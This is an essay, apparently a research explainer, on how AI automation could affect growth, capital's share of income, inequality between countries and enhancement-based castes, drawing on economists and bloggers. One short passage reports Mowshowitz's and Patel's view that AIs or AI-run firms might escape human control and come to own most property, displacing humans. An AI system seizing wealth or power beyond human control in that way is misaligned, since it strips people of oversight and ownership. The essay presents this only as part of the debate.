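In the first scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3%. In the second, output becomes infinite unless people must always do some essential tasks, such as comforting a patient with dementia. Jones and Tonetti consider both scenarios extreme and expect something in between. The second already looks too fast for today's economy, since its growth starts at about twice the usual American rate.

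The slow scenario is closer to explosive growth than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback between automation, output and research, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is about 2 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the slow one, where growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. A small error in the 0.95 figure could mean that growth explodes in the slow scenario too.

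Some of the inputs are uncertain. If the AI tool overestimated the pace of past automation by a factor of two, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, not 3.6. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and several have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half rather than 87%, although the two figures may cover different industries. The estimated gain in income by 2060 is 13%, but it was 19% in slides that Jones presented in February.

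The estimates have also changed since March. In slides dated 1 May for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts the same gain at 15% and revises the growth rate from 2.5% to 2.6%. Growth in the computer scenario, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% instead of nearly 10%. By July there was apparently a newer draft of the paper with an elasticity of 0.2. None of these changes affects the main result that growth accelerates very slowly if automation continues at its past pace.

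### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

Dominic Coey thinks the slow scenario leaves out most of what is new about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), he replied to an early draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040, pointing out that an economist could have built the same model ten years ago. New ideas in that model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that inventors would instead concentrate on a task that limits the whole economy's output, because automating it is extremely profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports him on this point with a separate model. When tasks are complements, investment in this second model leans towards tasks for which machines have little data to learn from, and automation keeps spreading.

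Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Companies could invest in more of them, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth. AI might also change quantities that Jones and Tonetti treat as fixed, such as how quickly extra research leads to new ideas. He admits that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model. His list is convincing about which way the estimates are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show by how much.

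Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks general-purpose robots will work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that AI will outperform people around 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He argues that AI began to learn in a general way about ten years ago, a change that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely reflect.

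McCluskey doesn't dispute the logic of weak links. He thinks the elasticity will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human, and he expects energy to be one of the new limits. He says the model would produce his forecast with his own assumptions. So his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about robots. AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming provides little evidence about robots, because those tasks don't involve physical work.

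### How long do new technologies take to spread?

Even very capable machines don't affect output until people use them. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920.

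Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Many had steam engines that still worked, and they gained little by replacing the engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of crowding them around a drive shaft, but this often meant building a new factory.

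In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread in much the same way. A new method first has to become a useful product. People then have to learn when to rely on it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

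The long-run growth record supports them. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but over thirty years rather than five. He notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's research agency held a race for them in 2005.

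AI could spread faster than electricity because much of what it needs is already in place. A firm doesn't have to rebuild its office for a digital worker that reads the same documents and answers the same emails as a human one. This advantage is smaller for AI that does only part of a job, because the firm still has to reorganise the rest, as Anthropic found with code review. Physical work also needs robots, which somebody has to manufacture, install and maintain.

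### Which assumption decides the result?

How fast machines take over the remaining human tasks matters more than the elasticity, σ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, automation adds about x/(1 − σ) percentage points to yearly growth in income per person, where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The table gives the result for the range of elasticities economists consider plausible.

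| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 5% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 13% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 21% | 26% | 30% | 42% | 70% |

At the historical pace of automation, explosive growth would require an elasticity of about 0.94, which is above this range and well above nearly all estimates. But at an elasticity of 0.3, growth would reach 30% if firms automated about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical pace. GATE, with an elasticity of about 0.6, produces explosive growth mainly because AI in that model takes over tasks within years instead of decades.

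AI that works only through a computer could not sustain this pace for long. Jones and Tonetti assume that about half of labour income pays for cognitive work. If firms automated a fifth of the remaining human tasks each year, they would run out of cognitive tasks in a little over three years. After that, growth could stay explosive only if robots took over physical work just as quickly.

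## How could AI divide society into lasting layers?

AI could divide people into lasting layers mainly by moving income from workers to the owners of machines, who can leave the machines to their children. It could also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones, and it might one day let wealthy families buy better minds and bodies. These changes could begin while people still do much of the work. Only the most extreme outcome, in which a few families own almost everything, requires machines that can do nearly every job.

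### Why has more capital usually meant higher wages?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations until a war or a reckless heir breaks up the fortunes. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Piketty is best known for the inequality r > g, where r is the yearly return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy. If r is 5% and g is 3%, a family that reinvests all its returns doubles its fortune relative to the economy in about 35 years. But in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), Piketty explains that r > g "is certainly not a problem in itself", and that a large gap between r and g amplifies differences that arise for other reasons, such as luck in earnings.

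When capital and labour are complements, accumulation tends to correct itself. A delivery company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, but once vans are standing idle, another driver is worth a lot. As owners accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise. If K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and σ the elasticity of substitution between them, then in the standard model

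capital income / labour income is proportional to (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers capital's share of income. The table shows what a 40% capital share becomes after capital per worker rises tenfold, with no change in technology.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 20% |
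| 1 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 51% |
| 2 | 68% |
| Perfect substitutes | 87% |

Piketty believed that the elasticity had been above one for centuries. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past, but that the elasticity will probably exceed one in the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was scarcer in the mid-twentieth century but its share of income didn't rise. Housing may explain this, because a house earns rent without needing workers. In a reanalysis that leaves housing out, the amount of capital and its share moved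 in opposite directions, as expected if capital and labour are complements.

### What changes under full automation?

If vans can drive themselves, a company that buys an eleventh van doesn't need an eleventh driver, so adding machines no longer raises demand for workers. More machines still produce more output, but nearly all of the income goes to their owners.

Trammell and Patel estimate the immediate effect with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans who own anything often own part of a house, and houses don't help build robots. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly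 traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Income inequality might therefore settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving could keep widening that gap. Suppose capital earns 30% a year. One family reinvests 90% of its income and another reinvests 70%, so their fortunes grow by 27% and 21% a year. If they start out equal, the first family is about eleven times as rich after fifty years. With a return of 5%, the same difference in saving would make it only 1.6 times as rich.

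Richer families may also earn higher returns. Large university endowments have done better than small ones, partly because they can hire better managers and invest in more deals. Private companies, in which most people can't invest directly, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Trammell has since played down this worry. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long, and he guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

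Inheritance would matter more because other ways of becoming rich would disappear. Young people now save from their wages, and founders of new companies displace some old fortunes. If AI did the work of both employees and founders, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich parents to respond by putting more wealth into trusts that stop their heirs from spending it.

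This spiral can happen without full automation. Accumulation raises capital's share whenever the elasticity is above one, and AI could push it above one by replacing many workers, even if others keep their jobs. But as long as wages are a large part of income, people without capital can still save some.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. He sees two ways it could. Machines might replace people perfectly in every task, or capital might grow without limit, so that wages became a negligible part of total income.

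Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to satisfy savers. Savers want perhaps 3% a year for postponing spending, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as it wears out and better models appear. Each additional $100,000 robot would then have to earn about $33,000 a year. If shortages of land or energy pushed returns below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

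Obsolescence may be a weaker brake than this suggests. Old robots lose value because new ones do more for the same money, so each dollar of investment also buys more. The day after Albrecht's article appeared, Trammell and Patel added a note explaining that by full automation they mean something looser than perfect substitution. Under this definition, machines could make every product or a close substitute, and capital would be abundant, but people might still work and even earn high wages. Albrecht's objection is a good argument against the claim that owners would get everything, but a weaker one against stratification. If 75% of all income went to capital and few families owned much capital, a person's inheritance would usually matter more than their job.

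Albrecht also criticises Trammell and Patel's remedy, a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 10% before tax. They then fund fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and wages fall. Under these assumptions, workers would be worse off in the long run even if the government gave them all the revenue, because the economy would produce less and savers would still get their 5%. The effect is smaller if savers are willing to accept less. International cooperation would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from consuming more and investing less.

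Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but they still favor it because they want to limit inequality itself. In a note added on 3 January 2026, they discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. This wouldn't discourage saving, but ownership would still become more concentrated. The right policy may depend on the stage of automation, since Albrecht's warning is most relevant while people still live mainly on wages.

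### Can machines pay for their own expansion?

Workers' savings help to pay for investment, for instance through pension funds. Automation that cuts wages could therefore run short of money. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when this stops being a constraint. Their model includes "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's job but that people can buy, own and multiply like any other machine. Automation "breaks away" when

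saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income ≥ the investment needed to maintain and extend automation

In this made-up example, owners save 30% of their income.

| | Before | After more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from ordinary capital | 40 | 39 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 31 |
| Human wages | 40 | 28 |
| Owners' saving | 18 | 21 |
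| Investment needed | 20 | 20.5 |

At first, owners need at least 2 from workers' savings. Afterwards they need nothing, because they receive a larger share of the income, even though output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can become self-financing without making the economy more productive. This can also happen under partial automation, so people may still do essential work after investors no longer need their savings.

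In the model, adding artificial labour raises total human pay as long as the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is 40%, the threshold is 2.5, so total pay can rise even when artificial labour replaces human labour fairly easily. Below the threshold, the extra output outweighs the work that people lose.

Near full automation, total labour income can shrink towards zero while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose every job has five essential tasks and needs a person until AI can do all five. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, spread randomly across jobs, the share of jobs that still need a person is 1 − β⁵. That is 41% when AI can do 90% of tasks, 5% at 99% and 0.5% at 99.9%. Near the end, each tenfold cut in the share of tasks AI can't do shrinks both the number of jobs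 and total pay about tenfold, so average pay per job need not fall, and it can rise if AI also makes the remaining workers more productive.

Average pay per job could then be a misleading guide to how workers are doing. If as many people as before want to work, their average labour income still falls towards zero. The model doesn't cover who gets the remaining jobs, but if the same people or families keep them, workers themselves will divide into layers.

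### Would today's owners keep what they own?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson gives three reasons to doubt the future Trammell and Patel describe. If machines can do everything, he argues, everyone can have every material thing they want, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He also finds it odd that AI so powerful would remain under human control and under the property laws of 2025. And he expects people to find new kinds of work, as they did when farming's share of American jobs fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later.

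Patel responds to the first point that the inequality itself would be wrong. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dos Capital*, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify some people's heirs owning whole galaxies, even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that outcome if the political system were stable. Abundance could end poverty, as Thompson says, but it wouldn't end stratification, because a comfortable family could still have no way of moving up. Even with today's technology, wealthy owners can also buy political influence and use it to protect their position.

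Mowshowitz takes the second doubt much further. He says Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows if people keep control of AI and governments keep enforcing property rights, but he sees little reason to expect either. AIs would be the best investors in such a world. If the law let them own property, they would gradually acquire most of it and replace humans as the top layer of society. If it didn't, they would have trouble doing business at all.

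Trammell and Patel's essay doesn't address this possibility, but it does discuss whether ordinary people could keep political power once nobody needed their work. They suggest that governments might still have to give people a say because technology will make it easier for individuals to do great damage. But a government that feared its citizens might watch them more closely instead. Mowshowitz also agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit that people would become less able to threaten the state as their economic value fell.

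In the later interview, Patel moved closer to Mowshowitz's view. He suggested that competition would favour AIs and AI-run firms that reinvest everything, and that their preferences could come to determine what the economy produces. A takeover by AI owners requires far more capable and independent systems than partial automation does.

### What if people want work done by people?

Thompson's third doubt is the most serious challenge to the prediction that labour's share of income will fall. He expects people to go on preferring human podcasters, artists and lovers, however good the machines become. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, sets out an economic theory of this preference. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person provided them, including nursing, teaching and childcare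 as well as the arts. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and analysis to AI, but patients might still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per café. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. When the print was the only copy instead of one of many, bids rose by 44% if a human had made it but by 21% if AI had been involved. People seem to feel that anything made by AI could always be copied.

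Imas expects demand for such work to grow as AI makes other things cheap. In the same way, as food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and workers moved from farms into factories and then services. Today the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas claims only that labour's share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay where it is.

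Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild taste for human work could have a huge effect. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. But machines can multiply, and the supply of human services is fixed, here at one unit per person. Prices are proportional to how much satisfaction one more unit brings, which leads to these shares of spending.

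| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them. They spend nearly everything on the services that are still scarce.

Trammell nonetheless thinks this probably won't happen, mainly because machines will also make new kinds of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still earn a tiny share of income. AI could speed up such inventions.

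He adds that time is limited. Going to a concert leaves less time for machine-made entertainment, and if that entertainment is good enough, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Some machine-made goods also stay valuable in any quantity because people use them to compete. If your opponent in court doubles their spending on AI lawyers, you may have to do the same. And a few very rich people who care more about growing their fortunes than spending them could keep buying machines indefinitely.

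Recent American history gives Trammell some support. He cites a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. That should raise labour's share of income as the country gets richer, but the share fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. This evidence isn't a direct test, since most of that labour was valued for what it produced and not because a person did it. Imas says the data needed to settle the question don't exist, because nobody has measured across a wide range of services how much more people would pay to keep a human involved. The disagreement is therefore about whether new machine-made products or the demand for human contact will grow faster.

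Even if Imas is right, human-valued work might not be open to everyone. A few star performers could earn most of the money. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get relational jobs through their relationships, so connections would matter more than knowledge. Parents can pass on their connections much as they pass on shares. Human-valued work would keep wages from vanishing under full automation, but it could still divide society into layers.

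### Could poor countries still catch up?

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to invent something new to grow, while poor ones can import existing machines and methods. A new factory adds a lot to output in a country where many people do unproductive work, and low wages there attract investors.

Trammell and Patel, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would end this advantage. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $20,000. If production needs only machines, both can grow at the same percentage rate, and the first stays ten times as rich. Foreigners might build robot factories in the poorer country, but they would own the profits. Natural resources would help some countries, though they earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners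 often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

The weaker version needs only partial automation. If a clothing factory in Germany no longer needs many workers, its owners have less reason to move it to Bangladesh, even if German hairdressers and nurses still have as much work as before. Imas worries that developing countries could lose their export markets this way. These countries also have less income to spend on the human services he hopes will replace factory jobs in rich countries.

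He can also imagine a better outcome, in which free AI models stay only months behind the best ones. People in Nigeria could then use nearly the same AI as people in California, and skip stages of development as they did with mobile banking. But having access to AI wouldn't make them owners of it. Trammell advises poorer countries to start buying shares in the world economy now, perhaps through government funds, though this would be easier for countries that already have money to invest. He also advises them to train people to use AI, in case full automation takes a long time.

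Divergence between countries could also make it harder to reduce inequality within them. Owners can avoid a tax by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all profits in the other. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could also go to places with few skilled workers, which today's factories can't easily do.

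### Could enhancement create biological castes?

Some writers fear a division based on biology rather than on money and shares, which can change hands. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined a future in which wealthy parents improve their children's genes and society splits into the "GenRich" and the "Naturals". Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* describes a version of this scenario in which couples with one partner from each class start to have trouble conceiving, and scientists predict that the classes will become separate species by the end of the third millennium.

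The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar argument. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Evolution right now is in the marketplace* quotes him as warning of "a real possibility of creating biological castes" in this century. He contrasts upgrading people with bringing everyone up to a norm. A country can finish vaccinating every child against measles, but upgrading has no end point, because another upgrade is always possible and the rich can buy it first. Bess adds that the gap would widen with each generation, because enhanced parents would have the means and the desire to enhance their children further.

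Kurzweil usually replies that information technologies start expensive and unreliable and become cheap as they improve. Mobile phones were once a luxury for bankers, and billions of people now own better ones. If the same happens with brain implants, only the first users will have to be rich.

This is a reasonable answer for an implant's computer parts. At the pace Epoch AI measured for AI chips, $1 million worth of computing would cost about $1,000 after 17 years. Brain surgery and years of medical follow-up haven't become cheaper nearly that fast. Kurzweil hopes nanobots will make surgery unnecessary, but the technology doesn't exist yet.

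Falling prices also don't close the gap if the rich are always a few versions ahead. Suppose each year's enhancement is 20% more powerful than the last, and everyone else gets it five years after the rich do. The enhancements of the rich are then always about 2.5 times as powerful as everyone else's. If the technology doubles in power every year, the same delay makes them 32 times as powerful. Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate, so on his view the delay would have to keep shrinking to stop the gap from growing. Harari's objection therefore still holds, unless upgrades reach a point where more power makes little difference to people's lives.

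Whether such castes would last depends on the kind of enhancement. Children inherit edited genes but not implants, so a family that relied on implants could lose its advantage within a generation if it lost its money. The two groups would become separate species only if they stopped having children together for a very long time, and people have rarely followed rules against intermarriage that strictly.

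None of this requires full automation, and Silver's version doesn't require AI at all. Enhancement would probably affect incomes most while people still compete for jobs, because a sharper memory or quicker mind could earn a higher salary, which could pay for the next upgrade. If machines did every job better than even an enhanced person, upgrades would add little to pay, but they could still bring longer life, status or a better chance of staying in control of the machines.

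## How fast does stratification happen?

Stratification takes about a century if the fortunes of the rich grow 2% a year faster than everyone else's, and about 20 years if they grow 10% a year faster. In the United States, the difference in growth has been a little over 1% a year since 1989. But the distribution of income and wealth has sometimes changed much faster, toward both equality and inequality. The clearest sign of AI's effect so far is that fewer young people are getting jobs in the occupations it affects most. It's hard to see any effect yet on how workers and owners divide national income.

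### Where does "a century" come from?

Suppose a group owns a third of all wealth, or one dollar for every two that everyone else owns. If its wealth grows 2% a year faster than theirs, that ratio of 0.5 rises by 2% a year and reaches about 3.6 after a century. The group then owns 3.6 dollars out of every 4.6, or 78%. For a starting share s and a yearly gap d, the share after t years is

s(1 + d)^t / (1 − s + s(1 + d)^t)

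The table shows how long a group that starts with a third would take to reach three larger shares.

| Yearly gap in growth | Years to own half | Years to own 78% | Years to own 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 139 | 397 | 580 |
| 1% | 70 | 199 | 290 |
| 2% | 35 | 100 | 146 |
| 5% | 14 | 41 | 59 |
| 10% | 7 | 21 | 30 |

So anyone who expects stratification to take a century is assuming that the gap in growth rates stays small. An economic explosion wouldn't necessarily widen it, because shares of wealth stay the same if everyone's wealth grows by 30% a year. But differences in saving have a larger effect when returns are high. With the saving rates of 90% and 70% used earlier, a rise in the return on capital from 5% to 30% widens the gap from about 1% a year to about 5%. The group would then reach 78% in about 40 years instead of 200.

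Taxes are also less effective against fast stratification. Suppose a government takes 40% of every large fortune when it passes to heirs, once every 30 years. This costs the family about 1.7% a year, which cancels most of a 2% gap. If the gap is 10%, the tax only delays the shift to 78% from 21 years to about 25.

The starting share of a third is realistic. According to the Federal Reserve's household accounts, the richest 1% of Americans owned about 23% of household wealth in 1989 and about 32% in 2025. This implies that their wealth grew roughly 1.3% a year faster than everyone else's. At that rate, they would need another 160 years to reach 78%. The richest 1% were also not the same families throughout, so their rising share is evidence of growing inequality but not necessarily of stratification.

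### Why do standard models change so slowly?

Economists often explain very high incomes with models of random growth. In these models, everyone's income changes by a random percentage each year, with the same odds for rich and poor. Because percentages compound, a few people with many good years end up with enormous incomes. People eventually retire and newcomers replace them, which stops incomes from spreading out forever.

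This produces the pattern that tax data show for top incomes, where the share of people earning more than w is proportional to w^(−1/η). A higher η means more inequality among the rich. The top 0.1% receive a fraction 10^(η − 1) of the income of the top 1%. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) puts η for the United States at 0.39 in 1973 and 0.66 in 2012, so that fraction rose from about 25% to 46%.

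Random growth can explain either level of inequality, but not such a quick move from one to the other. The reason is clearest in a version without luck, where each person's income grows at a steady rate until they retire, and one person in thirty retires each year. Top inequality, η, then equals the growth rate multiplied by thirty, so raising growth from 1.3% to 2.2% a year eventually raises η from 0.39 to 0.66. But at 2.2% a year, a newcomer needs 105 years to reach ten times the starting income. Until then, everyone above that level began work under the old growth rate, and the ratios between their incomes don't change. Gabaix and colleagues show that the same problem affects models of wealth, even though family fortunes, unlike most careers, can last a century.

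In a model that includes luck, the income distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape. Average income takes about 40 years, and measures that give most weight to the highest incomes take around 100. Gabaix and colleagues tested this by making yearly income changes in the model more variable from 1973 onwards, as some studies suggest they became. Top incomes rose far less in the model than they did in reality. Adding occasional large jumps in income didn't help.

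They found two changes that do speed the model up. One is to let some people's incomes temporarily grow much faster than others'. In their simulation, the fast group's lead in yearly growth rises from 5 to 13 percentage points, and a person stays in the group for six years on average, long enough to double their income relative to everyone else's. This reproduces the rise in American inequality, but they call the exercise suggestive because nobody has measured these rates well.

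The other change is a shock that raises high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. For example, if managers can suddenly apply their talent to much larger firms, the best managers gain most. If a shock raised everyone's income, as a multiple of a basic wage, to the power 1.2, top inequality would rise by a fifth at once. Someone earning ten times the basic wage would move to 16 times, and someone earning a hundred times would move to 251 times.

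Early employees of a successful AI company may have a few years of extraordinary income growth, and AI tools might let the best lawyer or designer serve many more clients. Either would make top incomes diverge well within a century.

### Does automation raise the return on wealth?

In the simplest textbook model, savers will provide any amount of capital at a fixed return. Automation briefly raises the return, savers fund more machines until it falls back, and in the long run workers receive all the gains. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, change one assumption. Families sometimes lose their fortunes, perhaps because a business fails or the heirs spend everything, so capital stays scarcer and automation raises its return permanently. In their basic model,

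r − ρ = pθα

Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the return savers need to keep their consumption constant, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. α is capital's share of income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Automation raises α, which raises r, so fortunes that survive grow faster.

They then asked what would have happened if automation had caused the whole rise in capital's share of American corporate income, from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. In a fuller version of the model, wages at the 25th percentile fall by 10%, wages near the top rise by 7%, and incomes at the 99.9th percentile rise by 55%. Productivity rises by only about 2%, so automation that adds little to output can still redistribute a lot of it. The model reproduces roughly 70% of the actual increase in top inequality.

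That is probably too much to attribute to automation, because firms' growing power to charge high prices may also have reduced labour's share, as Moll and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their model explains the size of changes in inequality better than their speed. Because it is a random-growth model, inequality changes slowly in it, a flaw that Gabaix and colleagues, including Moll, criticised in such models.

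In the model, society becomes very unequal without becoming firmly stratified, because the families at the top keep changing. Leaving investment risk aside, a surviving fortune outgrows the economy by about 2% a year before the automation and 2.6% after it. But each family has a 4.5% chance of losing its fortune in any year, so only about one in ninety keeps it for a century. If rich families made more use of trusts, as Trammell and Patel expect, the same returns would make stratification much more lasting.

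### How long did British workers wait?

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a long wait before wages catch up with output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that factory owners were growing rich while workers stayed poor. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. By 1900, output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were about 2.5 times their 1780 level, so wages had nearly caught up.

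Allen explains both the lag in wages and their later rise with the same process. New inventions made capital more valuable, and the profit rate doubled from about 10% to over 20%. Most saving came from people who owned property, so investment could catch up only as their profits grew. Once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages began to rise with output.

*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer and better estimates of output and prices, which weaken part of this account.

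| | Allen | Crafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker, 1780–1840 | +46% | +38% |
| Real wages, 1780–1840 | +12% | +18% |
| Labour's share of income in 1800 | 56% | 56% |
| Labour's share of income in 1860 | 44% | 60% |

The last row differs so much because of prices. Britain's manufactured exports, such as cotton cloth, fell quickly in price, but the things workers bought did not. Wages therefore rose slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought, but kept up with the value of what they produced. Labour's share depends on the comparison with the value of output, which Allen didn't have the price data to make. In Crafts's figures, profits still grew from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners.

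Crafts also thinks the slow rise in living standards was a better result than it looks. Population growth tripled to more than 1% a year, which would have cut wages by about a quarter under earlier conditions. He concludes that anyone looking for a case where labour-saving technology badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere".

Britain's experience is good evidence that living standards can lag behind output for two generations, but poor evidence that machines took income from workers as a class. The later recovery doesn't guarantee another one, because it depended on new machines needing people to run them, and AI might not.

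### How quickly has inequality changed since then?

In the twentieth century, the share of wealth held by the rich fell faster than it would rise if their wealth grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The richest 1% in Britain owned roughly 70% of personal wealth before the First World War and about 20% by 1980. For that to happen, their wealth had to grow more slowly than everyone else's, by more than 3 percentage points a year, for over sixty years.

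The distribution of American incomes changed even faster. In the tax data compiled by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, the top tenth's share of income fell from about 45% in 1940 to about a third by 1944. The government controlled wages during the war and raised the top rate of income tax to 94%. Unions grew until they represented about a third of workers, compared with about a tenth today. Bombing and inflation destroyed many European fortunes, but the United States suffered little damage at home, so policy must explain much of its change. Inequality also stayed lower for three decades after wage controls ended.

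Since about 1980, the trend has reversed. Moll and colleagues report that incomes in the lower half of the American distribution stagnated over forty years, while those at the 95th percentile doubled and those of the top 1% tripled. Capital income accounts for 30% to 70% of the growth at the very top, depending on the data. The rise in capital's share that they study happened before modern AI and amounts to 2.4 percentage points a decade. That is slightly faster than in the slow, stratified outcome described at the start, where capital's share rises two points a decade for a century.

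### Does social power decide who gains?

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, argues that forecasts about AI pay too little attention to power. His extreme example is working horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors replaced them. Horses had no say in what happened to them, but workers can vote, strike and rebel, and Turchin thinks their bargaining power matters more to their pay than supply and demand. In his view, American wages have lagged behind productivity since the 1970s mainly because unions and labour standards weakened and both political parties stopped serving most workers.

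Turchin expects AI to be more disruptive than earlier machines because it threatens educated people, who know how to organise. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010, and many newer lawyers already earn far less than they had hoped. If AI takes over much of their work, some may turn against the system and lead other discontented people. He expects this to happen within about a decade, long before slow stratification would be complete.

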